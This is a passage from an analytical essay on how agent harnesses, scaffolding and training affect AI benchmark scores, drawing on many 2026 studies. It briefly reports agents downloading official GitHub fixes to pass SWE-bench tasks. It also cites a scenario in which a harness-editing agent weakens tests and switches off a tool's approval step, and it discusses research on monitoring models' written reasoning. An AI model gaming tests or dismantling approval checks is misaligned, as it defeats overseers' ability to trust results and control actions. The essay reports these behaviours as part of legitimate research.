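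Both scores depend on the harness as well as the model. The standard harness is the same for every model, but it isn't neutral because it removes something that OpenAI's models had during training. The 99.9% score with the Provider Adapter is legitimate because the adapter contains no knowledge of the games, but it runs each company's models with different features. The standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the higher score is more informative about what someone could do with Astra, though it is only a minimum.

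### The same games with files and programs

The largest jump on matching tasks comes from putting results for GPT-5.6 Sol side by side. OpenAI's two runs used the 25 public games, as did Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*. Rodionov built an agent on Codex that saved every observation to a file and could write and run its own programs. At maximum reasoning effort, the results were:

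- 13.3% in the standard harness;
- 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings;
- 89.6% in Rodionov's general agent, whose code and prompts were the same for every kind of task;
- 97.9% in a version with procedures specific to ARC-AGI-3.

The specialized version sorted observations by level and attempt, required the model to keep a written account of how the game worked, and used a script to restart after a loss. It contained no solutions or additional rules of the games, but Rodionov had developed it in earlier work on the same test, so it may suit these games better than new ones.

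Memory can't account for the whole jump, because programs can also do work that the model would otherwise do by reasoning. When GPT-6 Astra played in a similar harness, it wrote maze solvers, planners and models of moving guards. ARC Prize regards such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad. Rodionov's runs also took place two months after OpenAI's, included images of the game, and ended after 1,500 actions on a level. His runs show how much a harness can add, but not which part of it is responsible.

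Some published jumps compare scores on different tasks. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares a result from 25 games, the size of the public set, with an official score of 30.16% for the same model, Claude Opus 5. The official score comes from the semi-private games, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the harness.

### Results across many kinds of tasks

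ARC-AGI-3 is a single test with an unusual standard harness. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), looked for harness effects on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The leaderboard records accuracy and cost for 18 models on tests of programming, web browsing, scientific work and other tasks. Many models ran twice on a test, once in a general harness and once in a harness built for that test. In the general harness, the model does everything by writing Python code, including searching the internet.

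In the most extreme cases, changing the harness gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress in AI cuts the price of a given level of performance by a factor of about ten each year. At that rate, the saving equals about two years of progress. Most of the specialized harnesses also raised accuracy, though some did so only by using many more tokens.

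The effect of changing the harness varied greatly between models. On a test of scientific programming, one specialized harness consistently made models more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, a test of questions that require searching and using tools, the same change helped some models and harmed others. Any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping the same order after the change, compared with 50% if the two rankings were unrelated.

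Gundlach and colleagues then asked how much harnesses and models each explain the variation in accuracy. Price and the choice of test together accounted for about 52% of it. Adding the harness to the calculation improved the prediction more than adding the model did, so they conclude that harnesses explain more of the variation in their data than models do.

This conclusion depends heavily on how the comparison was set up. The paper measures harnesses mainly against one general harness, and it acknowledges that a weaker baseline, such as one without tools, would make most of the others look far better. The calculation, however, favors harnesses in two ways. Most specialized harnesses appear on only one test, so the estimate for each can fit that test closely, while each model gets a single average effect across all tests. And because stronger models tend to cost more, adjusting for price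 first probably removes part of the models' effect.

In other results, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites results from the Agents' Last Exam test, where five harnesses with the same model differed by 4.9 points and twelve models in the same harness differed by 16.8. Which matters more depends on the harnesses and models researchers choose to compare, because including one very poor harness will make harnesses look important, and the same is true for models.

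### Small differences on programming tasks

Companies put a lot of work into programming harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex, so they should be a good place to look for large gains. In February 2026, METR compared them with two of its own general-purpose harnesses, which it had not tuned for any particular family of models. It measured each agent's time horizon, the length of task the agent completes about half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task.

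METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for both. It also compared Codex with Triframe, using OpenAI's GPT-5. In Triframe, copies of the model suggest several actions and other copies rate them before the agent carries one out. METR then resampled the results many times to see how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of resamples, so neither had a clear advantage. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have been slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

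METR raised Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens in case it needed more, but the result barely changed. A more likely explanation is that people normally use these products interactively, while METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although no user was present. METR also says that its versions of the two products were still unpolished, and that small changes to the prompts might improve them moderately.

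*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the ICML machine learning conference, tested two models in three open-source harnesses. Each of the six combinations attempted the same 50 command-line tasks once. With the same model, success rates differed between harnesses by zero to eight percentage points. Token use differed far more. With Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, the Goose harness used about 28,000 tokens per solved task, while OpenCode used about 1.1 million, or 40 times as many.

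A test of only 50 tasks is weak evidence that the harnesses are equally good. The 95% interval for the largest gap ran from 0 to 18 points, so the true difference could be large. Vats and Golev also gave all three harnesses nearly the same instructions, which probably made them more alike than the products people use.

Liu and Han accounted for chance more directly by rerunning the same agents unchanged. They tested seven models in three harnesses, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the SWE-bench programming test. In the typical comparison on the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered 13% of outcomes, the same share as repeating a run in the same harness. No harness was consistently best.

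The researchers ran four of the models on another 447 tasks, enough to rule out large differences in most cases. Eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses put the difference within five points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points, although mini-SWE-agent gives the model just one tool, a command line.

Some combinations did differ, but in opposite directions:

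- With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two by eight to nine points. The deficit was associated with replies that hit a length limit, which OpenCode did not let the model continue.
- With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in both of its runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20.

The setup of a test can easily distort its results. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked the internet. In an earlier study they cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one, so the connection alone can account for a gap of 54 points.

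### When the agent can look things up again

The two kinds of results may differ because an agent can recover lost information more easily in a programming task than in ARC-AGI-3. In a programming task, the files preserve most of the work. If an agent forgets what it changed or why a test failed, it can read the file or run the test again. This would explain why mini-SWE-agent does so well without any way of shortening its history. In ARC-AGI-3, the model has to infer unwritten rules from earlier moves, and if it forgets them, the current screen may not contain enough information to infer them again.

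Lencevicius tested this explanation with short artificial tasks. Early in each task, the model was given a fact that it needed much later to choose among ten options. One harness kept the full history, while another kept only the most recent 24,000 tokens, which no longer included the fact when the model had to choose. In half the tasks, the model could take an extra action to see the fact again.

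With the full history, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose correctly every time. With the shortened history, it still chose correctly in all 200 tasks where it could look up the missing fact, but in only 15 of the 200 where it couldn't, which is no better than guessing. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 also succeeded in all 200 tasks where it could look up the fact, but in none of the tasks where it couldn't, because it made no choice in those.

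Deleting old context did not reduce accuracy when the model could look up the missing fact. A model will fail if it needs a fact that can't be recovered, so a test made up only of recoverable information could hide the damage completely.

Inviting GPT-6 Luna to take notes raised its success on the unrecoverable tasks from 7.5% to 28.5%, a smaller gain than one might expect. The model used the fact it needed whenever its notes contained it, but they contained it in only 21.5% of tasks. To take useful notes, the model must predict what it will need, which is hard in an unfamiliar game.

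Lencevicius cites an experiment on ALFWorld, a different task made up of simulated household chores, in which deleting old context cut the success rate from 56.7% to 22.0%. In ARC-AGI-3, losing context should hurt more later in a game, when there is more to remember. Published runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash are consistent with this. With the standard harness, the model cleared 83% of the first and second levels it reached but only 58% of those from the fourth level on. With the Provider Adapter, it cleared 94% and 84%. But each failed run has exactly one level that it reached and didn't clear, so these percentages largely reflect where the runs stopped.

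The contrast between games and programming could also have other explanations. Developers train their models heavily on programming, so the weights may already contain good working habits that a harness would otherwise have to supply. They have also spent years improving programming harnesses, so jumps should be rarer there if Christiano is right, though this doesn't explain why such simple programming harnesses keep up. Stronger models may also need less help, since the results of GPT-4o, an older model, varied more between harnesses in Hao and colleagues' comparison. Lencevicius's artificial tasks avoid these complications, because the model and the kind of task stayed the same and only the chance to look the fact up changed.

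A model can have the right information and still not act on it reliably. The instructions for Rodionov's general agent included a rule for when to restart a game after losing. He then had a script apply the same rule instead of leaving the decision to the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its second-highest reasoning setting, the score rose from 77.3% to 84.6%.

Additional experience can even lower performance. In another of Rodionov's experiments, agents navigated mazes either immediately or after seven practice mazes in the same session. Practice lowered GPT-5.5's average score at both reasoning settings he tried, in one case from 50.9% to 46.7%. With practice, GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 60.4% to 62.6% at its second-highest setting. At its highest setting, practice helped with one version of the prompt and hurt with the other.

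## Whether the base model sets the limit

The practice mazes that helped GPT-5.6 Sol at one reasoning setting lowered the scores of GPT-5.5. The value of an addition can therefore depend on the model that receives it, which is part of what the limit claim says. But that claim covers at least three different statements. With C(M, H, B) again standing for the average score of model M in harness H with budget B, they are:

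- Ceiling: the best score a model can reach, over all allowed harnesses and budgets, falls short of a perfect one and is lower for weaker models.
- Threshold: a harness adds little or nothing until the model reaches a certain competence.
- Slope: the gain from a better harness, C(M, H₁, B) − C(M, H₀, B), steadily rises or steadily falls as models improve.

Any of these can hold without the others. In the earlier example of a task with 100 steps, a harness that catches 90% of errors adds 5 percentage points for the weakest model, 37 and 53 for the next two, and 9 for the strongest. The gain rises after a threshold and then falls. This example has no ceiling, because a harness that caught every error would bring all four models to 100%.

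### Three harnesses and five models

The slope is the easiest of the three to test, since it only takes the same few harnesses and a range of models. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, did this with questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. There were 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), and every combination of model and harness was meant to attempt each question three times. The harnesses were:

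- ReAct, the simple loop that METR also used;
- a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model, in which the rater either accepts the actor's answer or sends it back with a reason;
- a planner and an executor, in which the model first writes a complete plan without using any tools, then starts afresh with that plan and follows it.

Starace published several predictions before collecting the data. One was that the three strongest models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) would be less sensitive to the harness than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On Level 1 this was right. The gap between the best and worst harness was 25 percentage points for Haiku and 13 for Sonnet, but only 3 to 6 for the other three. On Level 2 it was wrong:

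| Model (Level 2) | ReAct | Planner, actor, rater | Planner, executor | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points |

Opus, the strongest of the Claude models, had the largest gap of all. In a statistical test, harness effects differed between models by far more than chance would produce, but not in the predicted direction. Starace rejected the prediction and concluded that the elicitation gap is "not guaranteed to shrink as models improve."

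The rejection is less secure than it looks, because the table leaves out many attempts by the Claude models. An error in how Anthropic's interface reported failed web requests cut these attempts short, all of them in the two harnesses with planners. Starace regards the results without them as the corrected reading. If we count them as failures instead, the gap on Level 2 falls to 14 points for Opus and 20 for Haiku, and Haiku becomes the most sensitive of the five models. The true figures are probably in between. The error occurred after the harness had removed old tool calls from the context, so it probably affected long attempts at hard questions most often, and leaving those out would make the harnesses with planners look better than they are.

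The other problem is that ReAct had a full web browser and no text editor, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and an editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore measures the effect of the tools as well as the loop. Only the two harnesses with planners had identical tools. Between those two, the weakest model, Haiku, was again the most sensitive to the choice of harness. Its Level 2 score differed by 26 points, compared with 11 for Gemini and less than five for each of the other three models.

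Two strong models do seem able to respond very differently to the same scaffolding. The version with a rater beat ReAct on Level 2 for all three Claude models, but it made no clear difference to Gemini or GPT-5.5. Starace takes this to mean that a model's family matters more than its strength. Part of the difference between families could come from the search tool, which used each company's own search service where one existed.

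The gains did not come from longer runs. On Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, against about nine and six for the other two, and it also produced the most output. After a tool error, it reached the right answer in only 38% of attempts, compared with 57% with the rater and 51% with the executor. Starace had also expected the planner and executor to do best on questions with attached documents, but they did not, although there were only 16 such questions. All five models ran with private reasoning switched off to limit costs, and a separate planner may help a model less if it already plans before it acts.

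### Points and odds

A model that already scores 90% can gain at most ten points, so the gain from a harness, measured in points, tends to shrink near the top of a scale even if the harness helps as much as before. Comparing odds instead of points is one way to correct for this. If p is the success rate, the odds are p/(1 − p), and a harness that doubles them takes one model from 50% to 67% and another from 90% to 95%. The logarithm of the odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], rises by the same amount whenever the odds are multiplied by the same factor, so doubling them always adds about 0.69.

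The survey of harnesses by Guo and colleagues collects published scores on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. Leaving out the companies' own harnesses, the ranges are:

| Model | Harnesses | Lowest | Highest | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 | 0.83 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 0.43 |
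| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 0.8 | 0.05 |

Guo and colleagues give a single range for the last two models, from 73.2% to 77.6%, a gap of 0.24 in log-odds. The lowest score is from Opus 4 and the highest is from Opus 4.5, so part of that gap is a difference between models.

The ranges narrow in log-odds as well as in points, so the 100% ceiling can't fully explain the narrowing. Both of the wide ranges depend on one early harness, the plain version of SWE-agent. Without it, the range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 49.0% to 53.6%, or 0.18 in log-odds, and the range for GPT-4o is 38.4% to 38.8%. The collection has no results for plain SWE-agent with the newer models, so the ranges may have narrowed because researchers stopped using a poor harness, rather than because stronger models depend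 less on a good one. The older models also tend to have more harnesses in the table, and each added harness can only widen a range or leave it unchanged.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on a command line, shows no such narrowing overall. Guo and colleagues found 20 models on its public leaderboard with at least three harnesses each. The median gap between a model's lowest and highest scores was 13.6 points, and some newer models had wider gaps than older ones. Scores ranged from 33.9% to 49.6% for GPT-5 (0.65 in log-odds) and from 59.4% to 80.2% for the later Gemini 3.1 Pro (1.02). These are voluntary submissions with different prompts and settings, and popular models attract more elaborate harnesses. The gap does shrink where the same two harnesses appear with two models. The Codex harness beat Terminus 2 by 14.4 points with GPT-5 and by 8.9 with GPT-5.2.

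Rodionov's game results show a third pattern. The harness built for ARC-AGI-3 beat the general one by 26 points with GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, but by 8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort. In log-odds, its advantage rose from about 1.1 to 1.7. The log-odds figures deserve little weight, because the score measures how efficiently a model plays and isn't a success rate, so its odds have no clear meaning. The weaker model's larger gain in points also came partly from higher spending. By Rodionov's measure of token cost, the special harness used nearly seven times as much as the general one with GPT-5.5, but less than twice as much with Sol.

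No choice of scale settles whether better models benefit more or less from a harness. In the 100-step example, the harness catches the same share of every model's errors, yet its benefit in log-odds falls steeply as the model improves. The safest reading is that the direction of the slope depends on the test, the pair of harnesses and the unit.

### Lifting a weak model above a stronger one

Many results contradict a simple version of the ceiling claim, that no harness can lift a model to the level of the next one up. On WebArena, a test of tasks on working copies of websites, GPT-4o scored 31.4% in a general harness called BrowserGym and 54.6% in a more specialized one, WebOperator. Gemini 3 Pro, a much newer model, scored 51.2% in BrowserGym. In Rodionov's experiments, GPT-5.5 in the special harness scored 71.1%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol in the general one (70.8%) at the same nominal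 reasoning setting, but GPT-5.5 used four times as many tokens.

However, the stronger model can also use a better harness. Gemini 3 Pro reached 71.6% on WebArena in its own specialized harness, and Sol reached 92.2% in Rodionov's. Specialization produced similar gains in log-odds for GPT-4o (0.97) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.88), so Gemini 3 Pro stayed ahead.

In Starace's data, the weakest model, Haiku, never caught up. Its best result on Level 2, 50.7%, is below Sonnet's worst, 52.3%, and the gap on Level 1 is much larger. Three harnesses are too few to reveal a ceiling, but the results show that changing the harness doesn't always make up for a weaker model.

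*AI4AI at Test-Time* went furthest in trying to improve a weak model's performance. Other models wrote harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, which was tested on theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what people know and want. For example, a question might ask where a character will look for an object that someone moved while the character was away. Each builder model received 195 sample questions with answers and could revise its harness any number of times. The researchers then ran the finished harness on 3,900 questions.

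Without a harness, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% over the four tests in the set, and the larger GPT-5.4 averaged 61.9%. In the 57 harnesses that the builders wrote for it, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 76.3%. It reached 91.2% in the best one, written by GPT-5.5, which corrected 1,717 of its wrong answers and made 105 right answers wrong. That is almost 30 points above GPT-5.4 alone, so the larger model's score without a harness was not a limit for the smaller model with one. But nobody tested GPT-5.4 in the same harness, so the comparison can't show that the smaller model had become the better one.

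### Whose competence is it?

The builder's knowledge is now part of the system, so the score no longer measures GPT-5.4-mini alone. Harnesses built by GPT-5.5 averaged 87.5%, while those built by Grok 0.1 averaged 56.3%. Claude Opus 4.7's harnesses improved from 71.1% to 85.6% as the researchers raised its reasoning effort, although the model answering the questions never changed.

Some of the harnesses hardly used that model. *AI4AI at Test-Time* reports, for 18 of the runs, the share of questions that ordinary code answered without help from GPT-5.4-mini. The share was 86% in the best run. In one run by Opus, code answered every question and got 87.9% right. As with the chess program in the harness, that score is evidence of Opus's programming ability, not of what GPT-5.4-mini can do. Across the runs, scores tended to be higher when code answered more of the questions (a correlation of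 0.72).

GPT-5.4-mini also built harnesses for itself, without a stronger model's help. With these, it averaged 68.1%, a gain of 19 points and more than GPT-5.4 scored alone. The small model could evidently write rules that it failed to apply when it answered the questions directly. The gain varied widely between tests. Its score rose from 50% to 98% on BigToM, where most questions depend on whether a character saw something happen, but only from 46.9% to 47.4% on MuMA-ToM, which involves conversations and several people's goals. Harnesses built by GPT-5.5 raised its MuMA-ToM score to 85.7%.

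Five of the builders also wrote harnesses for a stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Comparing the two models allows a check on the narrower claim that the base model sets the limit on tasks where it contributes the steps itself. If that claim is right, the two models should perform similarly on tasks where code carries out the steps and differ more on tasks where the model does.

| Test | Share answered by code | GPT-5.4-mini, alone and in harness | Gemini 3.5 Flash, alone and in harness | Remaining gap |
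|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 94% | 50%, 89% | 49%, 92% | 3 points |
| Hi-ToM | 51% | 57%, 73% | 82%, 77% | 4 points |
| MMToM-QA | 44% | 41%, 70% | 75%, 84% | 14 points |
| MuMA-ToM | 36% | 47%, 71% | 98%, 96% | 25 points |

The gaps follow that order, but there are only four tests, and the shares in the second column come from the runs with GPT-5.4-mini, including runs by other builders. The gap on Hi-ToM is small partly because the harness made Gemini perform worse.

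The last row still doesn't show GPT-5.4-mini's ceiling. The researchers also tried a harness that people had designed for theory-of-mind questions. With it, GPT-5.4-mini scored about 96% on MuMA-ToM and 93.9% overall, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 94.1% overall. The two models were 27 points apart on their own but almost level with this harness. Both were so close to a perfect score that a remaining difference in ability might not be visible. Still, the 71% in the table is far below what GPT-5.4-mini could reach on MuMA-ToM, and even the best automatically built harnesses reached only about 88% there.

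In the study's matched runs, the weaker model gained 26 points and the stronger one 11. The researchers describe a "headroom law", in which models that start further from a perfect score gain more (a correlation of 0.75). Some of that correlation is built in, because headroom and gain are both calculated by subtracting the starting score. The drops in score are more informative. The harnesses never lowered GPT-5.4-mini's average on any test, but they lowered Gemini's in nine of 20 cases, mostly on tests where it was already doing well.

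### A harness that a weak model cannot use

The clearest sign of a threshold is in the last column of Starace's scores, for the harness that makes the model write a whole plan before looking anything up. Compared with the simple loop, this harness raised Sonnet's Level 2 score by 19 points, Opus's by 27 and Gemini's by 17. GPT-5.5 gained six points and Haiku lost seven, and both changes could be chance. But Haiku's Level 1 score fell from 45.9% to 23.4%, far too large a drop to be chance.

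Haiku had the same tools in the harness with a rater and scored twice as high there on both levels, so the tools can't explain its lower scores here. A more likely explanation is that the executor depends on the plan. The planner even has to restate the answer format so that the executor doesn't miss it. This harness has no step for revising a bad plan, whereas with a rater the model can revise its plan after seeing what went wrong. Starace didn't test this explanation, and it rests on one weak model. Haiku also did very badly on the few questions with documents, so the plan may not have been the only problem.

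If the explanation is right, the threshold depends on the particular harness and the skill it relies on. Haiku was below the threshold for writing a plan blind but above the one for working with a reviewer. GPT-5.4-mini could program well enough to write its own harness for BigToM but not for MuMA-ToM. We therefore can't tell from a model's general score which harnesses will help it, but we can identify the step a harness leaves entirely to the model and measure the model's performance on that step separately.

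So one failed attempt at elicitation doesn't show that a weak model has reached its limit. An evaluator who tried one elaborate harness with Haiku on Level 2 and stopped when the score dropped would have missed a gain of 19 points from a different arrangement of the same parts.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

A related dispute concerns training, the layer below scaffolding. Reinforcement learning makes a pretrained model much better at reasoning, but it is unclear whether the model gains new abilities or just becomes more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. Because this training changes the weights, the answer bears on whether pretraining limits later training, but it can't show whether a finished model limits what a harness can do.

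Researchers usually examine this question with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose that, in a set of 100, a pretrained model has a 2% chance of solving each of 80 problems on any given attempt and no chance of solving the other 20. Suppose also that, after reinforcement learning, the model has a 90% chance per attempt on 60 of those 80 problems and no chance on the other 40 in the set.

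| Attempts per problem | Pretrained model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 54% |
| 10 | 15% | 60% |
| 200 | 79% | 60% |

The trained model is far ahead with one attempt, but the pretrained model has overtaken it by 200. In this invented case, training made some rare successes dependable, lost others and didn't enable the model to solve any problem it couldn't solve before. The opposite finding would be a trained model that solves problems the pretrained model never solves, however often it tries.

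Both findings need qualification. A thousand failures in a row show only, with 95% confidence, that the chance of success per attempt is below about 0.3%. A model can also reach a short numerical answer by guessing. If the answer is a whole number below 1,000, then 1,000 random guesses have about a 63% chance of including it. Researchers therefore have to check the reasoning as well as the answer before crediting the pretrained model with the ability. A skill that works once in 500 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt worked, so making it reliable is a real gain even if the skill isn't new.

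Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay from the time of Claude 3.7, argues that training after pretraining mostly draws out what is already there. It compares the pretrained model to the chassis and engine of a Formula 1 car, which a team keeps for the season while making the car much faster in other ways. One piece of evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems improved a model's mathematics more than a data set of 14.3 million worked examples did. The essay also gives a first-hand example of a small model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 while most of its pretraining was left unchanged.

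The essay accepts that this later training can teach new skills, and that it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new. Fast learning suggests that a skill was already latent in the base model, but doesn't prove it. A person who knows arithmetic can learn long multiplication in an afternoon, and few people would say that the method had been latent all along.

### Progress at a fixed level of pretraining

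If pretraining set a firm limit, models built on equally good pretraining should stop improving after a while. Testing this takes a measure of how good the pretraining was. The standard one is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For N tokens to which the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N].

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens, and a lower perplexity is better.

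In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights are public. Among models with equal perplexity after pretraining, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose 52% as fast over time as those of the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Roughly half of the progress therefore came from something other than better prediction. This makes it unlikely that pretraining sets a low ceiling that models have already reached. However, perplexity may not capture some improvements in pretraining, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

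Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives more weight to the base model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he writes that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly "harnessing the intelligence" that comes from training a model to predict text. The two views are compatible if earlier methods left much of that intelligence unused. Half of recent progress could then come from using it better, and the limit would be above present scores.

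Research on unwritten reasoning bears more directly on base-level competence. When a model writes out its reasoning, each step becomes input for the next, much as notes in a harness do. Otherwise it has to do more of the work internally. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang, Pachocki and others at OpenAI, examined unwritten reasoning because the company monitors its models partly by reading their written reasoning. The researchers found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without writing anything down, as do models with certain architectural changes. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that lower perplexity and better unwritten reasoning are strongly correlated, and that the correlation remains after later training.

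What a model can do in a single step seems to depend heavily on pretraining, and a harness has to work with those steps. It can still compensate by dividing a hard step into easier ones, as written reasoning does. Developers can learn from the correlation where better steps come from, but not how far a harness can go with the steps it has.

### A better model in the same harness

Newer models usually do much better in the same harness. Guo and colleagues report that in Terminus 2, the score on Terminal-Bench rose from 35.2% with GPT-5 to 54.0% with GPT-5.2 and 64.7% with GPT-5.3 Codex. In mini-SWE-agent, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. The rise from Sol to Astra in ARC-AGI-3's standard harness was larger still. None of these harnesses had reached its limit, so improving either the model or the harness could raise scores.

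Of the three versions of the limit claim, the threshold version is the best supported, as long as we apply it only to a particular harness and the skill that harness requires. Haiku's collapse without a reviewer is the best single example, but more weak models would have to show the same pattern before anyone could rely on it. The slope version does not hold in general, since stronger models gain more in some comparisons and less in others.

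A hard ceiling may exist, but no experiment here has found one. Each apparent ceiling was the best score among the harnesses tried, and another harness could raise it. On MuMA-ToM, the human-designed harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from about 88% to about 96%. The evidence does support a narrower claim that, where the model has to supply the steps, the stronger model usually stays ahead when both have a good harness. We can therefore say which of two models is likely to score higher, but not the highest score either can reach.

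## Harnesses that improve themselves, and teams of agents

GPT-5.4-mini gained 19 points on theory-of-mind questions when it used harnesses it had written for itself. A model that can improve its harness once might use the better harness to improve it again, so the harness could keep improving at a faster rate while the weights stay fixed. Researchers have looked for this effect by having an agent rewrite a harness repeatedly. Others have put many agents to work on one job, which adds another layer above the single agent.

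### From proof to trial and error

Programs that rewrite themselves are older than language models. EURISKO, from the early 1980s, could change its own problem-solving rules. But as Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, its success depended heavily on its user, who judged the results and removed bad rules by hand. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", which would change its own code only after proving that the change would help. For a long time nobody could build a practical one.

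The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) tests changes to its code instead of proving that they help. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one to rewrite its own code, then tests the result and either adds it to the archive or discards it. Its score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50% with the model's weights fixed. Because the agents write code, one that codes better may also be better at rewriting itself. However, the rules for choosing which agents to modify and for maintaining the archive never change. Other systems, such as Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, let the agents edit the improvement procedure too, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

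### One round of the loop

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, describe such a loop in detail. The same model, GPT-5.4, plays every role in it, so no stronger model supplies the ideas. The starting harness has only one tool, a command line. Each round then goes as follows:

1. A coding agent attempts every task at least twice, and the software saves a full record of each attempt, called a trace.
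2. A second agent reads the traces, works out why attempts failed or succeeded, and writes a report on each task and an overview of them all.
3. A third agent edits the harness, whose prompt, tools, memory and other parts are in separate files. With each edit it records the evidence for it, the tasks it should fix and the tasks it might break.
4. The coding agent attempts all the tasks again in the edited harness.
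5. The software compares the results with the predictions and undoes edits that did not work. The new traces are the material for the next round.

The editing agent can't change the tests, the choice of model or the reasoning budget. Without such restrictions, it could raise the score by making the tests easier. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes how small edits could add up to a loss of control. An agent might first edit a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then give a new tool permission to write files, and finally switch off the approval step for that tool.

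### What the loops gained

After ten rounds and about 32 hours, the score on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for OpenAI's Codex harness. Lin and colleagues then put each part of the evolved harness into the original harness separately.

| Parts taken from the evolved harness | All 89 tasks | 30 hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| Long-term memory | 75.3% | 63.3% |
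| Tools | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| Middleware | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| System prompt | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| All four | 77.0% | 53.3% |

Middleware is code that runs between the model and its tools. Here it forces a final check before the agent can finish. The memory holds only 12 lessons from earlier attempts but accounts for the largest gain. The system prompt, a page or two of general working rules, doesn't seem to help on its own.

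The three positive gains add up to 11.1 points, but all the parts together gained only 7.3. On the hardest tasks, the memory alone scored ten points higher than the complete harness. Lin and colleagues explain that several parts require similar final checks, so the agent uses up its turns repeating them. This weakens the case for expecting such loops to accelerate, because the more improvements a harness already has, the more likely a new one is to duplicate or disrupt them.

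The predictions from step 3 suggest that progress is also limited by the editing agent's poor ability to foresee what its edits will break. The agent correctly named about half of the tasks that its edits went on to fix, roughly five times the share expected from guessing. But it predicted only 11% of the tasks that its edits broke, compared with about 5% from guessing. The loop therefore produces both gains and setbacks, and depends on fresh tests to find the setbacks.

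*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gave the editing agent much more to read. Its editor, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, can read the code, scores and traces of every harness tried so far. In the most demanding setting, it opened a median of 82 files before each proposal. The paper tested the value of these records on text classification, where the harness decides which earlier examples to show the model. The median harness reached 50.0% accuracy when the editor had the traces, compared with 34.6% when it had only code and scores. Adding model-written summaries to the code and scores raised this only to 34.9%, so the summaries apparently left out the useful details.

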